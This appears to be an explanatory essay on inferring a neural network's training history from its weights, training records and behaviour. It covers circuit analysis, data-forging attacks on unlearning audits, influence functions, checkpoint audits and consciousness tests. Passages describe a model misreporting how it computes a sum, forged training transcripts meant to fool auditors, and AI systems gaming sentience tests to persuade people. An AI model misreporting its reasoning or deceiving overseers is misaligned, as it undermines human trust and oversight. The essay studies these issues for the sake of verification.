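On a single circle, some wrong answers can score almost as high as the right one. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. On the circle with *k* = 14, the answer 37 scores 1, but 29 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, one short of a full turn. On the circle with *k* = 35, 29 scores −0.99. The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and combined their scores. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as clock-like addition on several circles, each turning at a different rate.

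The researchers confirmed by ablation that the network relied on these circles. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the final scores, its predictions became much worse. When they kept the five and removed everything else, its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

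The researchers then traced how the method had developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to rely on the circles for those pairs. Its performance on both the training pairs and the others hardly changed during this period, so an examiner who only asked questions would have seen almost no sign of the shift. After that, a part of the training procedure that favours small weights removed what was left of the memorised answers, and performance on the other pairs suddenly improved.

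Nanda and colleagues could describe these stages because they followed the network throughout training. The finished network gives much less evidence of them. When they gave networks enough training data, performance on the training pairs and the other pairs improved together, without the delay. Two finished networks could therefore both add on circles even if only one had gone through a long period of memorising.

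### Different methods from the same data

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and others used a different method, the Pizza. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which method it learned, even with the same training data.

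A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between the two numbers being added. On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3 and 11 + 2 both make 1, and the midpoints of both pairs lie in the same direction from the centre, between 12 and 1. The midpoint of every pair that makes 1 lies on the line through the centre in that direction, so the network can work out the sum from the line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. Pizza networks reduce this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

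Which method a network learned depended largely on its width and on the strength of its attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input. The Clock has to multiply, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can easily calculate. About a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis.

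A Clock network and a Pizza network that both add perfectly give the same answers but score the possible answers differently. In a Pizza network, unlike in a Clock network, the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two added numbers are. An examiner who could see the scores might therefore tell the methods apart without looking inside either network.

Whether the methods count as different also depends on how closely we look. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) shows that the discs in Pizza networks are flattened versions of a doughnut shape that other networks form. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with different low-level details carry out one abstract algorithm. At that level of abstraction, an inspector who identified the method would learn even less about how a particular network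 had learned it.

Training on very different data can also produce similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures and also used trigonometric identities. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle. Such a circle is good evidence that a network can add, but it doesn't establish whether the network learned from symbols or pictures, or whether a person wrote its weights with a compiler such as Tracr.

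Failure to find a method is weak evidence that a network has only memorised its answers, because an inspector using an unsuitable form of analysis can easily miss the method. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a complicated mixture of all the possible frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this complexity came from using an analysis suited to addition. An analysis suited to multiplication showed a simple pattern, in which the networks multiply numbers by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

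### Stored and computed answers in a large model

Researchers can sometimes separate remembering from calculating in much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose activity is easier to interpret, then traced which activity contributed to each answer.

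In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It could have used a stored association between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital. Researchers found activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. They also found a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model had used both methods.

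The model used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other found the last digit using something like a stored table of single-digit sums. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school textbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. Its description was therefore poor evidence even of how it adds now.

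Lindsey and colleagues found their method satisfactory for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute model they studied may not work exactly as the original does. Even a perfect account of how the model does this sum would not show where it got its table of digits. It could have learned the table from arithmetic exercises, computer code or another model's answers.

### The same weights from different data

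Complete knowledge of a network's weights might not be enough to identify its training data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) reached this conclusion in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, which studies what happens when a person asks a company to remove their data from a trained model. Some removal methods aim to produce weights that the company could have reached by training without the data. Thudi and colleagues argue that having such weights doesn't prove the data was removed, because the company might also have been able to reach the original weights without it.

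Training has been compared to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, someone looking at the castle cannot tell which friend a given brick came from.

One step of training shows how different examples can have the same effect. Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*. Its loss is (wx − y)²/2, so the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases, is

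(wx − y)x.

If *w* is 0, the example *x* = 1, *y* = 2 has a gradient of (0 − 2) × 1, or −2. The example *x* = 2, *y* = 1 has a gradient of (0 − 1) × 2, which is also −2. If the training program subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weight, either example changes *w* from 0 to 0.2. Someone who knows that *w* started at 0 and is now 0.2 cannot tell which example the program used.

The two examples have the same effect only on this step. If the program uses the same example again, the first changes *w* to 0.38 and the second to 0.32. But someone who wanted to hide the real data could choose a new substitute for each step. When *w* is 0.2, the example *x* = 2, *y* = 1.3 has a gradient of −1.8, the same as the first example's. Continuing this way would produce a false training record in which every weight was correct but *x* was always 2, although in the real training it was always 1.

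Large networks usually train on batches of examples and use the average gradient of each batch. This makes approximate substitution easier. If the gradients of individual examples have a total variance of σ² around their mean, then for a random batch of *b* examples,

probability that the batch's average differs from the mean by at least ε ≤ σ²/(bε²).

Two large enough batches from the same source will probably have almost the same average gradient, even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues tested this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. For a training step that used a particular image, they searched for a batch without it that would change the weights in nearly the same way. The resulting weights were within 10^-4 of the real ones, and within about 10^-6 when the batches were large enough. They concluded that an auditor must check the training process itself, since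 neither the final weights nor a series of saved ones can prove that a company left out someone's data.

### How hard it is to get an exact match

Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that producing nearly the same weights is different from reproducing them exactly. They found conditions under which only one set of training examples could have produced a given training step exactly. Researchers can check these conditions on weights saved during training, and the conditions held at every point the team sampled. Earlier methods had classed some of these steps as ones that other data could have produced. Small errors also grew as training continued and led to noticeably different final models.

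Exact matches are harder to find as the number of weights increases. Suppose a model has two inputs and two weights, and predicts *y* by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. The gradient is now a pair of numbers, the prediction error times each input. An example with inputs (1, 0) can change only the first weight, and one with inputs (0, 1) can change only the second, so neither can replace the other unless both errors are zero and nothing changes. In a large network, a substitute example has to produce the same change as the original in every weight.

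An exact match isn't always a realistic requirement, because computers round numbers and different graphics chips may add them in a different order. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting differences by repeating real training steps. In one network, the repeated weights differed from the originals by about 10^-8 on the same type of chip and by up to 10^-6 on another. When the researchers replaced every example in a batch, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than the largest rounding differences. But when they replaced only one example in a hundred and used low-precision arithmetic, the error was sometimes about as small as an ordinary rounding difference, so an auditor could miss the removal of a single person's data.

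Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, offer a mathematical reason why good substitutes are rare. Under certain assumptions, the proportion of possible examples that imitate a given gradient to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where *d* is the number of values in an example and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 100, making ε ten times smaller reduces this bound by a factor of 10^50. Dixit and colleagues infer that anyone who forged a training record would need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for. This doesn't contradict the experiments by Thudi and colleagues, who searched for good substitutes and accepted small errors.

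These replies concern training steps for which the auditor knows the weights before and after. They do not show how to recover training data from a finished model. If we know only that *w* is now 0.2, even the example *x* = 1, *y* = 0 could have produced that value, by changing *w* from about 0.222. To exclude that example, we would need to know something about the starting weight.

### Swampman and ordinary networks

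Swampman is a counterexample if an exact match is possible, even if such matches are rare in practice. When he forms, he matches Davidson in every internal respect. An inspector could examine the connections in his brain, the scars on his skin or the isotopes in his bones, and each result would be just as likely for Davidson. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it was for conversation. The inspector would need evidence from outside Swampman's present state to tell the two apart.

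For the same reason, we cannot use inspection to distinguish a copied weights file from the original, or Turing's honestly taught P-type from the rigged one if both end in the same state.

Separate training runs almost never produce identical weights. By comparing weights, Zhu and colleagues showed that some of the differences can reveal a network's past even when its answers are misleading.

An inspector can weigh other internal evidence as they would a system's answers, by asking how often each history produces a given structure. Researchers who estimate these rates from models with known histories would also need to vary the models' settings and starting weights. Otherwise they might attribute a difference like that between the Clock and Pizza algorithms to the training data when attention strength caused it.

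The inspector also has to consider whether anyone had a reason to disguise the model's past. Someone could make its history look different by training it towards a structure chosen in advance, as Gupta and colleagues did openly.

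## Training records and systems raised on known experience

A network's weights may be consistent with many training histories, but its developer usually knows which one happened. The developer chose the training text, decided its order and saved copies of the model during training. With complete records, an examiner could look up what a model learned from instead of inferring it from the model's answers. Few companies publish such records, so most research on them uses open models or comes from people working inside a company.

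### Searching the training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo language models. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that finds phrases in a reply from one of these models that also appear word for word in that data. For one of the models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the text from the model's later training.

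Searching all the training data for every reply would take far too long, so the tool uses an index made in advance. The index is in effect a list of passages, one starting at each position in the data and running to the end, sorted alphabetically. If a phrase occurs in the data, a passage beginning with it will be at its alphabetical place in the list. If the whole phrase doesn't occur, the passages on either side of that place show how much of its beginning does. The tool does one such lookup from each position in the reply and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the phrases that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 for an average reply of 458 tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each. The main part of the process takes about four and a half seconds.

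In one test, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from an American mathematics competition. One line of its working gave 210 as the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and a search tool found the same line in text from the model's later training. Someone who read only the solution might have assumed that the model did this calculation afresh, and it may have, even though the line was in its training text. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the reply.

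A failure to find a match is also hard to interpret, because a model can learn from a document without repeating its words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. The new names broke the matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and for longer pieces of code the tool no longer ranked the true source first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's answers to moral questions and found little copied text. About 86 per cent of the copied tokens were in the reasoning the model wrote before answering, and only about 1 per cent were in the decision itself. The matches therefore revealed very little about where the model's moral judgements came from.

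If a long sentence in a model's reply appears nowhere in its complete training data, a search of that data can rule out the simple explanation that the model memorised the sentence in training.

### Estimating which examples mattered

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected an answer is to train the model again without it and compare the results. Nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents. Researchers can instead estimate the result with an influence function:

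influence = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example).

Here L is the model's loss on a piece of text. The query is a question together with the answer under investigation, and the example is a training document. The gradient ∇L(example) lists, for each weight in the model, the rate at which the loss on that document changes as the weight increases. ∇L(query) is the same kind of list for the query. H, the Hessian, is a table of how these rates, averaged over the training data, change as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the effect of counting one document slightly more in training into the distance the weights would move before the effect of the rest of the data balanced it. The ᵀ turns the list it follows from a column into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.

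That number is the rate at which the query's loss changes as the example's weight in training increases. A negative number means the example helps the model give this answer.

Take again the one-weight model that predicts *y* as *wx*, with a loss of (wx − y)²/2. It trains on two examples. Both have *x* = 1, but *y* is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. The average loss is lowest when *w* is 3, and H is 1. Now ask about the query *x* = 2, *y* = 8, for which the model predicts 6. The query's gradient is (6 − 8) × 2, or −4, and the second example's is 3 − 4, or −1. The influence of the second example is therefore

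−(−4) × 1 × (−1) = −4.

The query's loss is currently 2, and each training example's loss has a weight of 0.5 in the average. If we raise the second example's weight to 0.51 and leave the first at 0.5, the formula predicts that the query's loss will fall by about 0.04, to 1.96. Retraining gives the same result to two decimal places. The first example has an influence of +4 because it pulls *w* away from the value that minimises the query's loss.

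The formula is less accurate for large changes. If we remove the second example, the formula predicts that the query's loss will rise from 2 to 4, but *w* falls to 2 and the loss rises to 8. Removing one document among millions is a much smaller change, so the formula is more accurate there. However, if a model can learn the same thing from a hundred documents, each may have almost no influence, even though the model couldn't learn it if all hundred were removed.

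Researchers also have to approximate H for large models. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so they treat the model's layers as independent and leave out some of the weights.

### Stored answers and learned procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to investigate how two models from Cohere learned to do simple mathematics. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion weights and had trained on the same text. The researchers ranked 5 million documents sampled from that text by their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions. Half the questions were factual, such as what the tallest mountain in the world is. The others asked for two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution to a linear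 equation.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The sample did contain many of these answers, and for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found steps of the solution in documents outside the top 500.

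The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed how to solve the type of problem being asked. For all 20 slope questions with the larger model, and 16 with the smaller one, the top 100 documents included one that explained how to calculate a slope or gave code for it. One contained a short JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions usually showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

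These results are good evidence that the models had not simply stored the answers to such problems. They are not conclusive, because the sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, and a few documents outside it might have mattered more. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple sums. They also left the models' later training out of their analysis. In a separate check with a smaller set of training text, retraining a model without the documents their method ranked as influential reduced its accuracy more than retraining it without the same number of randomly chosen documents.

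An examiner could have learned part of this by asking for slopes with unusual numbers, since a model with only stored answers would fail. But the examiner could not have found the JavaScript function that way. Even the ranking doesn't show whether a programmer or another language model wrote the function.

### Dating an ability

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at a known point in training. An examiner can give every checkpoint the same test to find out roughly when the model acquired an ability. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every thousand steps, and the model can't write a rhyming couplet at step 6,000 but can at step 7,000. Text first used in training after step 7,000 can't explain how the model learned to rhyme. If the developer trained the model on another model's answers only after that step, distillation can't be the source of the ability.

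It is harder to tell which of the earlier documents mattered. The text from the last thousand steps may only have completed something that began much earlier. In the network that learned to add on circles, Nanda and colleagues found that the method had been developing for thousands of passes before the network got better at new sums. A researcher could test this by going back to step 6,000 and continuing training on different text. If the model still learned to rhyme by step 7,000, the original text from those steps was not essential.

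An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because of how the test is scored, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued about language models in 2023. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of a sum right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 80 to 95 per cent, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole sum right rises from about 11 to 60 per cent. An examiner who counted only perfect answers might conclude that learning began much later than it did.

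Checkpoints also contain evidence of when a model read a particular text. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a small model on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved it every thousand steps. They measured how much better each checkpoint predicted a stretch of training text than it predicted unseen text. On average, this advantage was largest at the first checkpoint after the model read the text, then gradually faded.

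### Checking a developer's record

Developers can falsify records of training, so outsiders need a way to check them. Choi and colleagues propose that the developer give an auditor a "training transcript", which contains the data, the code and all the checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains it on the text that the transcript lists for that segment, and compares the result with the later one. Rounding differences mean that the weights won't match exactly, so the auditor calculates

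error = distance between the two results / average distance that the weights moved,

where the average covers the original segment and the repeated one. A small error supports the transcript.

Repeating every segment would take about as much computation as the original training, so the auditor can check only some of them. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the transcript misreports 100 of them. An auditor who repeats 20 segments chosen at random has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one that is misreported. If the transcript misreports only 10 segments, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

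The memorisation effect helps the auditor decide, with less computation, which segments to repeat. The auditor can test 1 per cent of the listed text in each segment to see whether the model's advantage on it jumps at the expected checkpoint. Choi and colleagues estimate that their checks would add only 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training, not counting any segments the auditor then repeats.

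Even then, different examples can sometimes produce the same change in the weights. Choi and colleagues reduce this problem by making the order of the data depend on the data itself. A standard mathematical function turns the whole dataset into a number, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single character in one document produces a completely different order. Substituting a carefully chosen example at a particular step would therefore change which example came at that step.

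The researchers tested these checks mainly on a model with 124 million weights, and they do not claim that the checks prove a transcript correct. The checks can miss small amounts of undisclosed text. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody can fix the order of the data in advance because the model learns partly from its own attempts. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

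### Learning from one child's recordings

A researcher can choose a system's experience before it learns anything, as Turing wanted to do with his school, instead of investigating a record afterwards. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover roughly 1 per cent of his waking hours in that period.

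The network had one part for images and another for written language, and according to Scientific American, the two parts translated their inputs into the same mathematical space. The researchers paired still frames from the recordings with what people were saying to the child at that moment. Training then moved the numbers for each frame closer to those for its own utterance and further from those for other utterances. If people often said "ball" when a ball was in view, the word and images of balls would end up close together.

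In one test, the network had to match a word to one of four pictures. It was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Another version, trained with the utterances attached to the wrong frames, did little better than chance, so the result depended on pairing utterances with the right frames. The network could also match some words to pictures of objects that were not in the recordings. But it had difficulty naming objects in unfamiliar scenes, as Anna Mao notes on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics.

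The design rules out the possibility that the network learned these words from the web, from another model or from millions of captioned pictures. An examiner could not have ruled this out from the test scores, because CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored only a little higher on the same test.

The experiment does not rule out help from people. People had transcribed the speech, so the network didn't have to work out where words began and ended. The child had also turned his head towards things that interested him, and the adults had often talked about what he was doing. The network learned from the results of those choices without making any of its own. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn this much from a recording of someone else's interactions with things, but not that the child learned in the same way.

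### Limits on the amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, requires entrants to train a language model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter version (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The organisers chose the larger limit because a child encounters about that many words by age 13. Commercial models learn from tens of thousands of times as much text. The 2026 round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

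Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that the best entries in the first round did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions of words. If a model trained on such a small, known body of text handles English grammar well, its skill cannot have required more text than a person encounters. This is useful evidence against the common claim that language models are fluent only because they were trained on so much text.

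But the competition limits the amount of text more strictly than the kind. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text the organisers supplied in the first round was text a child might plausibly hear or read. The rest included Wikipedia. Entrants could also train their models on the same text many times, while a child hears most sentences once. Michael Hu and colleagues found in 2024 that entries that used more computing power tended to do better.

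Text that is closer to a child's experience does not always produce a better model. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither training on conversations nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a small model communicate well. Other kinds of experience may also matter, or the learning method may be at fault.

Some versions of the competition allow help that weakens the conclusion about how a model acquired its competence. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. The small model might stay within its word limit even though the larger one was trained on far more text. Its good grammar could therefore come partly from the larger model, as in distillation.

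### Text from before a chosen date

Historians and economists have a different reason to restrict training data. A model trained on accounts of the First World War can't show what people in 1913 might have expected, and one trained on this year's financial news can't be tested fairly on predicting it. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on text from before a fixed date. The table uses descriptions from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish.

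| Models | Training text | Latest date of the text |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 80 billion tokens | From 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| ChronoGPT | Text available by each date | One version for each year from 1999 to 2024 |
| TiMaGPT | Wikipedia and news | Twelve versions, from 2011 to 2022 |

A strict 1913 cutoff excludes everything that people or machines wrote later. TypewriterLM's training data could include *The Pickwick Papers* and Shakespeare's sonnets, but not Turing's dialogue about them. If the model explained why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, it could not be repeating the witness's answer from that dialogue or copying another language model, but it could still be drawing on a Victorian essay about the same sonnet.

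A cutoff can also separate what a model learned in training from what it learned in conversation. Suppose an examiner shows a model with a 1913 cutoff a few lines of a modern programming language, explains what they do, and asks for another. If the model writes a correct line, it must have worked out the language from the examples, perhaps with help from old books on algebra and logic. A correct line from an ordinary model would not be evidence of this, because it has probably been trained on millions of programs.

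The date on a document isn't always reliable, so later text can leak into the training data. An old novel may have a modern introduction, or a library catalogue may give the wrong year. Researchers look for such leaks by measuring the probability a model gives to the words in descriptions of dated events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, points out that this needs a control model. For example, if a modern model predicts descriptions of events before and after 1913 equally well, while the old-text model predicts the later ones much less well, the cutoff has probably worked. Without the control, the difference might only mean that the later descriptions are harder to predict. Luo and colleagues made a set of 2,344 events to test both what TypewriterLM has learned about its own period and whether it has learned too much about ours.

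A model trained only on old books just continues text, so it needs further training to answer questions, and that training is another way modern knowledge could leak in. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM further on questions and answers, and restricted the answers to words from historical documents. This excludes words like "television", but if a modern model helped write the answers, they might still express modern ideas in old words.

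It is much easier to make a model sound old. *Lüshi-1840* notes that MonadGPT, a fine-tuned modern model, has no real cutoff. Someone who chatted with MonadGPT about everyday subjects might well believe it had read nothing modern. To discover otherwise, they would need to know how it was made or happen to ask about something it should not have known.

### Keeping talk of consciousness out

Restricted training may be especially useful for questions about consciousness, because ordinary language models are trained on so much of what people say about it. In 2022 a Google engineer published conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, whose replies included a statement that it was afraid of being switched off. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the case in an essay excerpted in YFile (2023). They accept that people's reports of hopes and fears are evidence of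 sentience, the capacity to feel. But LaMDA was trained on a huge amount of human writing, which included such reports and even discussions of what a machine would have to say to convince people that it was sentient.

Andrews and Birch call this the "gaming problem". A system that isn't sentient games the test when it uses what it learned from people to imitate behaviour likely to persuade them that it is. It doesn't have to intend to deceive anybody. LSE (2023) adds that persuading users of its sentience could serve many of the objectives an AI system might have, whether or not it could feel. If a system trained on human accounts of fear is about as likely to plead for its life whether or not it feels fear, its plea is little evidence that it is afraid.

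In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch contrasts AI systems with animals. A scientist who sees a mouse behave as if it were in pain doesn't have to worry that the mouse has studied what humans find persuasive. We know enough about how mice live to rule that out, so their behaviour can count as evidence of pain. A machine's behaviour might also count as evidence if we controlled what the machine learned.

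The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test of this kind, the AI Consciousness Test (ACT), in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?* Developers would keep an AI system "boxed in", without access to the internet or to information about conscious experience and the brain. An examiner would then ask whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts. Harder questions would cover minds that swap bodies or survive death, and then the philosophy of consciousness. In the most demanding version, the examiner would wait to see whether the system invented such ideas by itself.

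Schneider and Turner argue that people grasp these ideas quickly because they know from the inside what experience is like. A system without experience would find them very difficult unless it had learned about them from us, which the box is meant to prevent. They treat a pass as sufficient but not necessary evidence of consciousness, since babies and animals would fail.

Isolating a model after training would be too late. Disconnecting an ordinary language model from the internet doesn't remove what it has already learned from human writing. The isolation has to cover all of its training, so the examiner would have to rely on the kinds of records described above.

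Finding suitable text would also be hard. Text from before a 1913 cutoff would still discuss ghosts, souls and Descartes, and even speech to small children includes questions about whether they are sad or had a bad dream. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) discusses Altman's similar question of what an AI system would be like if developers removed all talk of subjective experience from its training data. It suggests an experiment with WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, and reports that the model gave a plain factual answer when asked whether anyone survived the Titanic. This is very weak evidence on Altman's question, because Wikipedia has long articles about consciousness and the Titanic question isn't about consciousness.

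Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call the right amount of knowledge an "epistemic sweet spot". One of Schneider's sample questions asks the system whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. The system has to know what survival is to understand the question, and it probably needs words such as "sad" or "afraid" to reply as a conscious being might. A clever system might use these words to construct a convincing answer without feeling anything. A system that knew less might be conscious but unable to understand the question.

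Their main objection would apply even if developers found the right amount. People want a test because they worry that a system could talk convincingly about consciousness through some internal process that involves no experience. If such a system passes the ACT, there will in principle be an explanation of how its parts produced each answer. It might have associated deletion with not surviving, not surviving with death, and death with sadness, and so replied that it would be sad. A pass gives people who already worried about such processes no reason to stop, because the box did not change how the system works, and people who never had the worry didn't need the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this the "audience problem".

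The objection convincingly counters the claim that a pass would be sufficient. Bishop (2018), for example, in a reply also called *Is Anyone Home?*, doubts that computation can produce consciousness at all, so a pass could hardly change his mind. But the box would still rule out one important history, in which the system got its talk of inner experience from ours. The ACT could therefore be strong evidence for someone who doubted only because a system might be repeating human words. Udell and Schwitzgebel themselves think the method could be valuable, particularly if researchers also inspected how the system arrived at its answers.

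Researchers could avoid human language altogether. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes putting artificial agents in an environment where they have to develop their own way of communicating, and studying whether they come up with a word for something like consciousness. The agents could not have copied such a word from people, but the researchers would have to work out its meaning from how the agents used it. The paper takes no position on whether such agents would have experiences.

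### Whose word an examiner relies on

Each of these experiments relies on a record of what went into a system rather than an inference from its behaviour, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the record. Ruis and colleagues worked with Cohere's private data, so most readers have to accept their description of it. Anyone can search the OLMo data, but they still have to assume that the institute published everything it used. Repeating the training would be a much better check, but few people could pay for it.

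Smaller experiments require less trust. A university can train a model on 100 million words, so another team can repeat a BabyLM result from the start. That team still has to trust whoever collected the words. If a file of children's stories includes some written by a language model, every repetition will use the same stories, and the results will agree. An auditor using Choi and colleagues' method can confirm that a developer trained on a certain file, but not that people wrote its contents.

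Their method also moves some of the trust from the developer to the auditor, who needs access to confidential data and suitable computers. The public would normally learn only the auditor's verdict. Someone using a chat service would have to trust the company that the model answering them was the one with the audited record. They could not confirm this from the conversation if another model gave the same answers.

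Records can be wrong even when nobody has been dishonest. The developers of the Pythia models published their data, its order and many checkpoints, which is why Choi and colleagues could use them. Yet a test by Kuditipudi and colleagues indicated that the documentation for one of these models probably named the wrong dataset. They could run that test only because the developers had released both the model and their records.
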